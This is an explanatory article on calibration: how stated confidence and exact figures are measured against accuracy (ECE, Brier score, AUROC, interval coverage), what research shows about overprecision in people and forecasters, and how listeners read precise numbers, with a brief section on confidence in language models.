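# Stated confidence and exact figures: how far to believe people and AI systems

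## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. A person who says "I'm 80% sure" on a hundred occasions and is right on about eighty of them is well calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) begins its account of research on weather forecasts in 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, urged forecasters to attach a number to each prediction. Psychologists later tested the calibration of ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions, and computer scientists now test that of AI systems. In every case, the listener has much the same problem of deciding how far to believe a figure, which may or may not come with a sign of how reliable it is.

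### One length, three answers

Asked how long the Missouri River is, one person might answer "2,611 miles", another "about 2,600 miles", and a third "between 2,300 and 2,900 miles, 90% sure". The US Geological Survey (USGS) lists the river at 2,540 miles in *Rivers of the World*.

Accuracy is how close an answer is to the truth. The first answer misses by 71 miles and the second by 60; the midpoint of the third is also 60 miles off. Precision is how specific an answer is. The first is specific to a single mile, the second to about a hundred miles, and the third to 600. Confidence is how sure the speaker is, and only the third speaker has stated it.

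One answer can be more accurate than another and still be too precise. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, imagine two people guessing the height of Mount Everest, which they take to be 8,844.43 metres. One says "9km" and the other "8925 metres". The second guess is nearer by about 75 metres. In the physical sciences, a reading is understood to be accurate to within half the smallest unit on the instrument. By that convention, "9km" means 8.5 to 9.5 kilometres, a range that contains the true height, while "8925 metres" means 8,924.5 to 8,925.5 metres, a range that misses it by about 80 metres.

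An exact figure can signal confidence that the speaker has not stated. A listener who hears "2,611 miles" may suppose that the speaker looked it up, while one who hears "about 2,600" may suppose a rough memory. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes an experiment by the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues that used the wordings "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" to test how readers judge an answerer's confidence. The signal is ambiguous, because some people round out of habit and a speaker can give four digits without having any reason for the last two. For river lengths, the last digit is doubtful even in a reference book. USGS warns that these lengths depend on the measuring technique, the scale of the map and "somewhat arbitrary decisions", such as whether to start from the most distant headwater or from the stream commonly called the source.

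None of the three river answers is well or badly calibrated on its own. Calibration is a property of a long run of statements, so every measure of it needs many answers. The third speaker's range does contain 2,540, but 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten, and a single hit is almost no evidence of calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a judge who assigns a probability of .7 to a proposition that turns out to be false. That doesn't invalidate the judgment. But if the judge assigns .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 of them are true, something is wrong.

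### Three kinds of overconfidence

People use "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three of them, using the example of students who have just taken a ten-question quiz.

A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. A student who guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class did better has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the truth, whether one's guess is too high or too low. Suppose a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five. If twenty of them scored above five, the group was too sure, even though those twenty had underrated their own work.

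Moore and Healy put this formally by treating a belief about a score as a spread of probabilities over all the scores from 0 to 10. Overestimation means that the average of the spread lies above the real score. For overplacement they take the lead that a student believes she has over another quiz taker and subtract the lead she really has:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other) − (own score − score of the other)

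The subtraction matters because some people who think they are better than others are right. Overprecision means the spread is too narrow, wherever the average lies.

Exact figures can be checked for overprecision. When someone says that a river is 2,611 miles long, a checker can test whether the true length is as close to that figure as its precision implies. She isn't rating her own ability or comparing herself with anybody. To measure overprecision, researchers usually ask questions with numerical answers, have people put a 90% range around each answer, and count how many ranges contain the true value.

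Much of the evidence comes from a different format, which mixes overestimation with overprecision. The researcher asks, for instance, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asks for the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the chosen answer is right. In this format, being too sure of the answer is the same as overrating one's chance of success, so the two errors can't be told apart. According to Moore and Healy, about 74% of the studies of overestimation used this format. Research on AI systems has the same problem. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven AI models how likely each of their answers was to be right, and acknowledge in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. They suggest asking for a predicted score on a whole test, and for how certain that prediction is. A student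 who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed would then be recorded as both underestimating her score and being overprecise.

### Two sources of confidence in a language model

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and chatbots use one to produce their answers. The model computes a probability, called a token probability, for every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token and repeats the process. After training the model to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which often uses human ratings or automatic rewards. Post-training also changes the token probabilities.

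A researcher can get two numbers out of a model. One is the token probability of the answer. The other is stated confidence, which the model generates as text, such as "90%", when the researcher asks how sure it is. The two can differ, and they measure different things. A token probability applies to a particular wording. If a model's probability is split between "2,540 miles" and "roughly 2,500 miles", each wording gets a lower figure, though both are decent answers. Michael and colleagues note that nobody designed token probabilities to capture the chance that an answer as a whole is correct. The formulas below work for either number and for a person's "90% sure", which makes it possible to compare people with models.

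### Twenty answers, scored

In symbols, a respondent is calibrated if, for every level of confidence q,

P(answer is right | stated confidence is q) = q

which is the condition that *TCE* (2023) sets for a program that assigns probabilities to yes-or-no outcomes. The probability on the left is a long-run figure, which a finite set of answers can only estimate. Researchers therefore take the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence and measure how far it lies from q.

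Suppose a respondent answers twenty questions. On ten of them the stated confidence is 90%, and seven of those answers are right. On the other ten it is 60%, and six are right. That makes thirteen right out of twenty, an accuracy of 65%. Mean stated confidence is 75%. The simplest measure is the difference:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of answers right = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10

or ten percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. The weakness of this measure is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Had eight of the 60% answers been right, accuracy would have been 75% and overconfidence exactly zero, with the respondent twenty points too sure at one level and twenty points too unsure at the other.

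A reliability diagram, which psychologists call a calibration curve, shows each confidence level separately. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a researcher collects many answers with their probabilities, sorts them into groups of similar confidence (.60 to .69, say), works out the share right in each group, and plots that share against the group's mean confidence. With confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side, a perfectly calibrated respondent's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The twenty answers give two points, one on the diagonal at 60% and one well below it, at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. The plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, and a reader needs those counts. Brier (1950) made this objection about rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts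 Expressed in Terms of Probability*, arguing that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are until one also knows how often the forecaster used each category.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with each group (or "bin") weighted by its share of the answers:

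ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over the bins. For the twenty answers, this is ½ × |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. When one bad bin could do real harm, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) suggests also looking at the largest gap, the maximum calibration error, which is 0.20 here.

ECE uses absolute distances, so errors in different bins can't cancel, but the result doesn't show the direction of the error. An ECE of 0.10 can come from overconfidence or underconfidence. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence alongside it.

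A more serious limitation is that stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless to a listener. If a second respondent gets the same thirteen questions right and says "65%" every time, mean confidence equals accuracy, the single point sits on the diagonal, and ECE is 0. The listener learns the respondent's average accuracy but nothing about which answers to check.

The Brier score goes some way to meeting the problem. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a way of scoring forecasts that gave the forecaster no reason to say anything other than what he thought. The score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

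Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so ran from 0 to 2. Most people now use the version above, which gives half as much.) A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The first respondent's total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 4.90, and dividing by twenty gives 0.245.

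Stating confidence honestly minimizes the expected penalty under this rule. If an answer's real chance of being right is q and the respondent states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The respondent controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence increases the penalty on average.

The respondent who always says 65% scores 0.2275, which is better than 0.245. To see why, it helps to take the score apart. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a method, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that splits the Brier score into three terms. When a respondent first picks an answer and then rates it, the split reads:

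Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration term − resolution term

Here c is the overall share of answers that were right, so the first term depends only on how much the respondent knows. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy at each level. The resolution term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy, and it grows as the respondent gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the first respondent the three terms are 0.2275, 0.02 and 0.0025, and 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245. The respondent separated the answers a little, since the 90% group was right more often than the 60% group, but the gain from this was an eighth of the loss from saying 90% when 70% was warranted. If the respondent had said 70% instead of 90%, the score would have been 0.225, slightly better than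 the score for always saying 65%.

This ability to sort right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination, and it does not depend on the average level of confidence. A common measure of it, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A respondent who separates the two perfectly gets 1, and one whose confidence carries no information gets 0.5. The first respondent has 13 × 7 = 91 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 of them, the two tie in 45, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 18. The AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5)/91, or about 0.55, barely better than the constant respondent's 0.5. AUROC does not measure the level of confidence, so a respondent who cut every stated probability to a tenth of its value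 would keep the same AUROC but become severely underconfident.

| Respondent (twenty answers) | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (7 right), ten at 60% (6 right) | 65% | +10 points | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| All at 65% (13 right) | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 70% (7 right), ten at 60% (6 right) | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| Ten at 90% (7 right), ten at 60% (8 right) | 75% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.43 |

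The bottom two rows have the same Brier score, even though one respondent is perfectly calibrated and the other gets more questions right but is right less often when it is more confident. The Brier score combines knowledge, calibration and sorting into a single figure, so a better score doesn't prove better calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the converse point that a model with a poor overall score can still be calibrated.

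### Scoring ranges

When an answer is a range rather than a single value, such as "between 2,300 and 2,900 miles, 90% sure", calibration is measured by coverage, or the hit rate, which is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. Ninety per cent ranges should have 90% coverage, and lower coverage means overprecision. Some researchers ask for the ends of the range separately, as fractiles. The .05 fractile is the value that the respondent thinks the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and the .95 fractile is the value they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, so the pair encloses a 90% range.

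Coverage takes no account of width. A respondent could reach 90% by giving nine ranges from zero to a billion and a tenth that is sure to miss. Real speakers don't do this, because listeners want to learn something. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, compare three forecasts of next year's inflation: "5%", "4–6%" and "2–20%". The widest is the likeliest to come true and the least use to anyone with a decision to make. Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and they score an estimate by its error relative to the precision it claims:

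normalised error = (t − m) / g

where t is the true value, m the best guess or the midpoint of the range, and g the width of the range. When m is the midpoint, the range contains the truth exactly when this number lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For the Missouri, and ignoring the sign, the 600-mile range gives 60/600 = 0.1. Reading "about 2,600" as correct to the nearest hundred gives 60/100 = 0.6, a near miss. Reading "2,611" as correct to the nearest mile gives 71. The first two speakers might object that they never claimed any such width, and they'd have a point. The calculation scores what the digits imply under the measuring convention, and the speaker may have meant something looser.

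### Common errors in measurement

Small samples are the most serious problem, and the twenty answers in the example are far too few. A respondent whose 90% answers really are right 90% of the time will still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time. ECE also counts every chance deviation as error. If a perfectly calibrated respondent gave ten answers at 90% and ten at 60%, luck alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.095, close to the 0.10 in the example. With a hundred answers at each level, the average would fall to about 0.03. The ten-point overconfidence in the example is hardly more reliable, since chance would typically move that number by about nine points in a run of twenty answers.

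Researchers often get a larger sample by pooling many people who answered the same few questions. This steadies the average, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong with some confidence. A handful of these in a short quiz can make a whole population look overconfident. The remedy is to ask more questions rather than recruit more people.

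ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In the last row of the table, two narrow bins give an ECE of 0.20. Putting all twenty answers into one bin running from 50% to 100% gives an ECE of 0, because the errors cancel inside the bin. Very narrow bins each hold too few answers for a stable estimate. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the number of bins giving the least bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, mathematically derive a best number of bins for the two usual schemes, bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of answers.

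Even the edges of the bins matter, because people and models often give round numbers, so an answer at exactly 90% may share a bin with those at 85% or those at 95%, depending on which edge the analyst includes. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, to keep claims of certainty separate. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) mentions alternatives to fixed bins, including adaptive and smooth versions of ECE. The plain version is still widely used, as Pavlovic (2025) observes in *Understanding Model Calibration*, perhaps because it is easy and good enough for most purposes. ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same bins and roughly the same number of answers.

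Comparing groups that took tests of different difficulty is the error most likely to mislead a reader. Suppose a respondent states 75% confidence in every answer. If 85% of the answers are right on an easy test, the respondent is ten points underconfident. If 60% are right on a hard test, the respondent is fifteen points overconfident, even though their stated confidence hasn't changed. Real respondents' confidence does change with difficulty, but usually less than their accuracy does. This produces the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. If one study tests doctors on hard cases and another tests students on easy trivia, the difference in overconfidence may come entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

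One fix is to score everyone on the same questions. Michael and colleagues compared their models only on questions that every model had answered in usable form. This can distort the results if the discarded questions were the hard ones, and so can letting respondents decline to answer, unless the scoring accounts for it. Identical questions aren't enough for comparing people with language models, because a question that is hard for one may be easy for the other. It is safer to compare people and models that got about the same share right.

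## How accurate people's confidence in their own figures is

When people give a 90% range for a figure they don't know, the range contains the true value only about half the time. Researchers measure this by asking people for ranges for ten or forty quantities and counting how many contain the true value. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) cites earlier experiments in which people typically missed between four and seven times in ten, when 90% ranges should miss about once.

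### The Harvard experiments

Much of this research goes back to Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a chapter that first circulated as a draft in 1969. Their respondents were mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each of ten unknown quantities, a student stated five fractiles: the median, the two quartiles (which enclose a 50% range) and an outer pair. Alpert and Raiffa described the outer pair differently to different groups, and Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results:

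| Outer limits the students had to state | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| .01 and .99 fractiles | 2% | 46% |
| .001 and .999 fractiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" possible values | almost none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | almost none | 38% |

The students should have missed one time in fifty under the first instruction and one time in five hundred under the second, but the miss rates were nearly the same. The stated level of confidence seems to have had little effect on the limits they set. Their 50% ranges were also too narrow, with about twice as many true values outside as inside.

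Ten questions is a small set, and the choice of questions mattered. Two of the ten asked about the students themselves, such as what proportion preferred bourbon to Scotch. On those two, the 50% ranges contained the truth 58% of the time, and the truth fell outside the outer limits only 17% of the time. Later researchers got similar results with other questions and other people, so the general finding doesn't depend on this one quiz.

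### Whether experts do better

Most of these experiments asked students trivia questions, and people might do better on subjects they know. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for the same forty quantities, twenty about UCSD and twenty about the IT industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for effects of expertise.

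On questions that asked for a percentage, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. That should have made their ranges contain the truth more often, but they also gave narrower ranges, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts did modestly better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this was an exception, because the IT quantities averaged more than 27 billion and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough at that scale.

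In a second experiment, 136 other students guessed the first one's results on the percentage questions. They expected experts' ranges to contain the correct figure about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48%. They were nearly right about novices but greatly overestimated experts. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges, centred closer to the correct figure. A client who consults an expert for a closer estimate will probably get one, but can't count on the expert's 90% ranges to contain the correct figure 90% of the time.

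These experts knew their field but didn't estimate such figures for a living. Economic forecasters do, and they find out within a year or two how accurate they were. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, economists divide 100% among ranges such as "growth of 1 to 2%". Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 forecasts from the survey, going back to 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when they put 100% on a single range, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

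The forecasts showed little optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so the errors did not come from wishful thinking. The article also notes that Campbell and Moore split the data in two and gave priority to results that held in both halves. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, much like McKenzie's experts. Some of the thirty-point gap may come from the scoring method, which uses each forecaster's favourite bin, the one whose probability they are most likely to have overstated.

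An analysis of the whole spread of each forecast gives more mixed results. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2024) describes a test on economists' forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. The test divides each forecast's squared error by the variance that the forecaster's own probabilities imply. The average should be 1 if the stated uncertainty is accurate. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between 2 and 4, so errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as the stated uncertainty implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below 1, so the economists were, if anything, underconfident. The long-range result is statistically significant only for output growth more than six quarters ahead.

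Some weather forecasters do much better than this. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked forecasters for 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, the actual temperature fell outside the range 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another, against an ideal of 25%. But another group of forecasters, predicting temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, did about as badly as Alpert and Raiffa's students. Daily practice on one narrow question seems to help, but the skill may not extend much beyond that question.

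### The effect of the question's format

Hit rates also depend on how the researcher asks. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) asked people for 80% ranges in two mathematically equivalent ways. When people gave the whole range at once, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they separately gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, the range contained the truth 57% of the time. Perhaps two questions make people search their memory twice, once for reasons the true number might be small and once for reasons it might be large.

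A bigger change is to give people the figure and ask them for the probability. David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards compared formats using twenty quantities and groups of seven to nine people. When people had to give values to match set probabilities, 34% of true values fell outside their 98% ranges. When people judged how likely it was that, say, Canada had more than 25 million inhabitants, 5% fell outside, close to the ideal of 2%. The groups were tiny, but Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin (2004) found the same pattern. Their participants were heavily overconfident when they produced ranges, but the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged the probability that the same ranges contained the true value.

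A hit rate of 50% therefore depends partly on how the question was asked. Comparing two groups of people, or people with language models, requires asking both in the same way.

### Hard questions and easy questions

The New York Fed found too much confidence about the distant future and too little about the near future, which looks like the hard-easy effect. Psychologists first studied that effect mainly in two-choice quizzes, and some argue that much of the effect in those quizzes is a statistical artefact.

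Part of the argument is that the ends of the confidence scale limit the direction of error. In a two-choice quiz, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so any error in stated confidence appears as underconfidence for someone who gets every answer right and as overconfidence for someone who gets only half right.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out in 1994 that random error in stated confidence can look like bias. Suppose a respondent has a 70% chance of being right on half the questions and a 90% chance on the other half, but states a figure that is ten points too high or too low, at random. Of the answers given with 100% confidence, 90% will be right, while 70% of those given with 60% confidence will be right. A researcher who groups the answers by confidence will report overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom, although the respondent has no bias. Sorting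 questions by difficulty creates a similar illusion. A question will count as hard if the usual clues mislead many people into missing it, but nobody could have known to lower their confidence in advance.

Juslin, Winman and Henrik Olsson (2000) reviewed the two-choice studies and found that the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared once they controlled for such artefacts. They also found less overconfidence when researchers drew questions at random from a field than when they picked them by hand.

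This defence works less well for ranges. Random error does lower hit rates, because a range that is too narrow loses more hits than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. If errors follow a bell curve, and half of a person's ranges are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide, coverage drops from 90% to about 79%, which is still far above 50%. Soll and Klayman concluded that varying widths were a minor cause, and that ranges were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as calibration required.

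Difficulty seems to matter for ranges too, though the evidence is thin. Gordon Pitz asked people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three equally likely parts, so the middle part should have contained the true value 33% of the time. It did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

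Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave an early explanation of why people's ranges are too narrow. They proposed that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Judith Selvidge later found that people did better when they stated the median and quartiles first, with 8% of true values falling outside their 98% ranges, compared with 16% for people who started with the extremes. If staying too close to a best guess were the only cause, starting from the middle should have made the ranges worse.

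Moore (2023), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, attributes the error to people not thinking of most of the ways they could be wrong about a number. This fits the format effects, since asking about each end of a range, or about each possible value, brings up possibilities people would otherwise skip. An experiment by Thomas Brown, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, suggests how much people can overlook. Brown gave 31 people the past figures for each quantity they had to forecast, such as eight years of the consumer price index. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time, although on eleven of the fourteen questions a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained it.

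Sampling accounts, which Juslin and his colleagues developed, put the fault in the evidence rather than in the reasoning. On this view a person who has to estimate a city's population recalls a few similar cities and reports their spread faithfully. The trouble is that a small sample usually has a smaller spread than the population it came from. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If a person recalls n comparable cases at random and gives the lowest and highest as the range, the chance that a further case falls inside is

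(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With three cases this is 50%, about the usual hit rate. The person would need nineteen cases to reach 90%. The account also explains why people do better when they judge a ready-made range. On average, the share of a small sample that falls inside given limits is right, but the sample's spread is too small.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, separate two kinds of uncertainty that a good range must include. They asked people, for example, how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia commutes each day. Commutes differ from person to person, and the respondent doesn't know exactly how they differ. Suppose real commutes have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the respondent's estimate of the average could easily be off by 10 minutes. The respondent's probability distribution should then have a standard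 deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 minutes.

Participants assigned a probability to each of several bins. Soll and colleagues then compared the spread of those probabilities with the spread of the real outcomes and with the spread that calibration would have required. Across three experiments, people's probabilities were about as spread out as the real outcomes. People did not add the extra spread needed to account for their own ignorance, even though they knew they were ignorant.

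This last finding conflicts most with the idea that people fail to notice how little they know. McKenzie and colleagues mention other evidence against that idea. When researchers ask people afterwards how many of their ranges were right, the answers fall between the requested confidence level and their actual hit rate. People seem to be partly aware that their 90% ranges contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. The two explanations may well be compatible, since a person can overlook some ways of being wrong and also fail to allow for the doubts they do have. Moore is an author of both accounts.

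### Whether a narrow range is a mistake

Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which suggests that people may have good reason to give narrow ranges. McKenzie and colleagues add that people may prefer a narrow range even when it misses the true value. If a house sells for $525,000, many would still rate an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 above one of $200,000 to $800,000. On this view, respondents in these experiments are trying to give a useful answer, as they do in everyday life.

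The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern use the same idea to explain the format effects. When people give a range for the population of the United Kingdom, a narrower range rules out more possibilities, so wanting to be informative leads them to narrow it. When they estimate how likely it is that the population exceeds 60 million, "95%" is no more informative than "50%", because each is one answer from the same list. Wanting to be informative then doesn't affect their answers, and they look better calibrated.

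McKenzie and colleagues asked for 90% ranges and told participants to expect about four misses in forty, but the participants missed more than twenty. Hession and McCarthy urged graduate students to check that half of the probability lay between their quartiles, and most of those who then changed their ranges made them narrower. Pitz had six people bet on their own estimates a few days later. If they had privately thought their middle ranges too narrow, they should have bet on the outer regions, but they strongly preferred the middle. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but their bets suggest that they believed their ranges and weren't narrowing them to be helpful.

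Paying people according to the ranges they give could provide a better test. Paying only when the range contains the true figure would reward absurdly wide ranges. A better rule charges people for the width of their 90% range, plus twenty times the distance of any miss, so they expect to lose the least by giving the range they actually believe. If people paid this way gave much wider ranges, the informativeness account would be much better supported.

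A range that is too narrow can harm whoever plans around it, whatever the speaker's motive. McKenzie and colleagues retell the case of an American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales and sized a new factory to match. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand.

### What makes people's ranges better

The most promising change is to divide all the possible values of a quantity into intervals and have people assign a probability to each one. Uriel Haran, Moore and Carey Morewedge (2010) did this and computed 90% ranges from the answers. These ranges were considerably better calibrated than the ones people stated directly. People who had first done this exercise also gave better ranges when they later answered in the ordinary way. In the older comparison by Seaver and colleagues, the miss rate was 5% when people gave probabilities and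 34% when they didn't.

Using bins does not eliminate overconfidence, though. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has used them for decades, and Soll and colleagues used them in the experiments where people failed to allow for their own ignorance.

Listing what they don't know also makes people's confidence more accurate. Daniel Walters and colleagues (2017) had people write down the relevant information they were missing before rating their confidence in an answer. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than considering why another answer might be right. It lowered confidence only on topics where people had been overconfident, whereas a general warning to be humble could also make well-calibrated people underconfident. The quiz questions offered only two answers, so the size of the benefit for numerical ranges is less certain.

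Training with feedback has the longest record. Alpert and Raiffa showed students their results after ten questions, urged them to spread their extreme values, and gave them ten more. Schaefer and Borcherding gave 22 students four sessions with detailed feedback, and Pickhardt and Wallace ran five or six rounds. Lichtenstein and colleagues report how often the truth fell outside 98% ranges in each case:

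| Training | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups | 39% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, a further group | 21% | 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 39% | 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five rounds | 32% | 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six rounds | 46% | 24% |

Training cut misses by roughly 40% to 70%, but no group came near its target miss rate of 2%. People's confidence is more accurate when they judge the probability of definite events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) reports that thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points over three years, and by one point when they had training and worked in teams.

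People who have no time for training can use arithmetic to widen their ranges. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests that people first write down a range that feels reasonable, without trying to correct it. If such ranges usually contain the true value a third of the time, a bell curve implies that they need to be about 1.5 times as wide to reach 50%. For quantities that can't be negative, people should widen the range by ratios. Gelman tried this on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, and widened his first range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards to 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure was 89,214, which was already inside the first range. By the same reasoning, a 90% range that contains the true value only half the time needs to be about 2.4 times as wide. The original range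 is therefore about 42% of the width it needs to be, close to Soll and Klayman's figure of 40%.

The multiplier is an average, and Alpert and Raiffa had warned that the error varies widely between questions and between people. The multiplier can also overcorrect if the speaker has already widened the range. Gelman sent the idea to the psychologist Jon Baron, who doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently and thought that changing how people approach the question might help more.

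## Whether precise numbers earn more trust than they deserve

People take an exact figure as a sign that the speaker is sure of it, and they tend to prefer advice from people who give one. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often those people are right. In a small Australian experiment, participants' more exact answers were only slightly more accurate than their rounder ones, and the participants who never rounded made larger errors than everyone else.

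### More digits, more confidence

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Danny Oppenheimer tested how people react to extra digits in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014). In the first of two experiments, InvestmentNews reports, 187 undergraduates read other people's supposed answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each answerer was. Some answers were more exact and others rounder, such as "20.85 miles" and "21 miles", a pair quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. The students judged people who gave more digits to be more confident.

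The second experiment tested whether this impression affects whose advice people want. The researchers paid 163 people to play a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which they gave price ranges for three objects. Players first saw suggestions from the audience, some round ("$60") and some not ("$63"). When they then chose audience members to help them with later prices, they were more likely to pick those who had given the more precise suggestions.

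Oppenheimer warned that using precise figures to win trust could backfire. Some legal research suggests that people become more sceptical of a very confident speaker who turns out to be wrong, and a more specific figure is easier to get wrong.

The choice of unit has a similar effect even when the quantity is the same. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, gave 90 students an announcement about a construction project that would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". The students circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The two dates were on average 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". Most of the difference came from expected delays. Students who read "1 year" thought the project could finish 97 days late, compared with 52 days for those who read "52 weeks".

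The unit also affected what people chose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to imagine renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike through difficult terrain. One device cost $15 and had a battery life of "up to 2 hours", and the other cost $25 and lasted "up to 3 hours". Half of the participants saw all the times in minutes instead. The cheaper device was chosen by 57% of people when its battery life was "up to 120 minutes", but by only 26% when it was "up to 2 hours". A separate group, asked how long the batteries would really last, expected 106 minutes from the "120 minutes" battery and 89 minutes from the "2 hours" one, which is just too short for the hike.

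### Why listeners read digits this way

Zhang and Schwarz explain these results with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice proposed that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, which means being truthful, relevant and clear, and giving as much information as they need but no more. So when a speaker uses a finer unit than she has to, listeners infer that she knows the quantity that precisely, and they expect the true value to be close to her figure. For example, people waiting for a friend who said she would arrive "in 2 hours" won't worry if she is half an hour late, but they might wonder what had happened to her if she had said "in 115 minutes".

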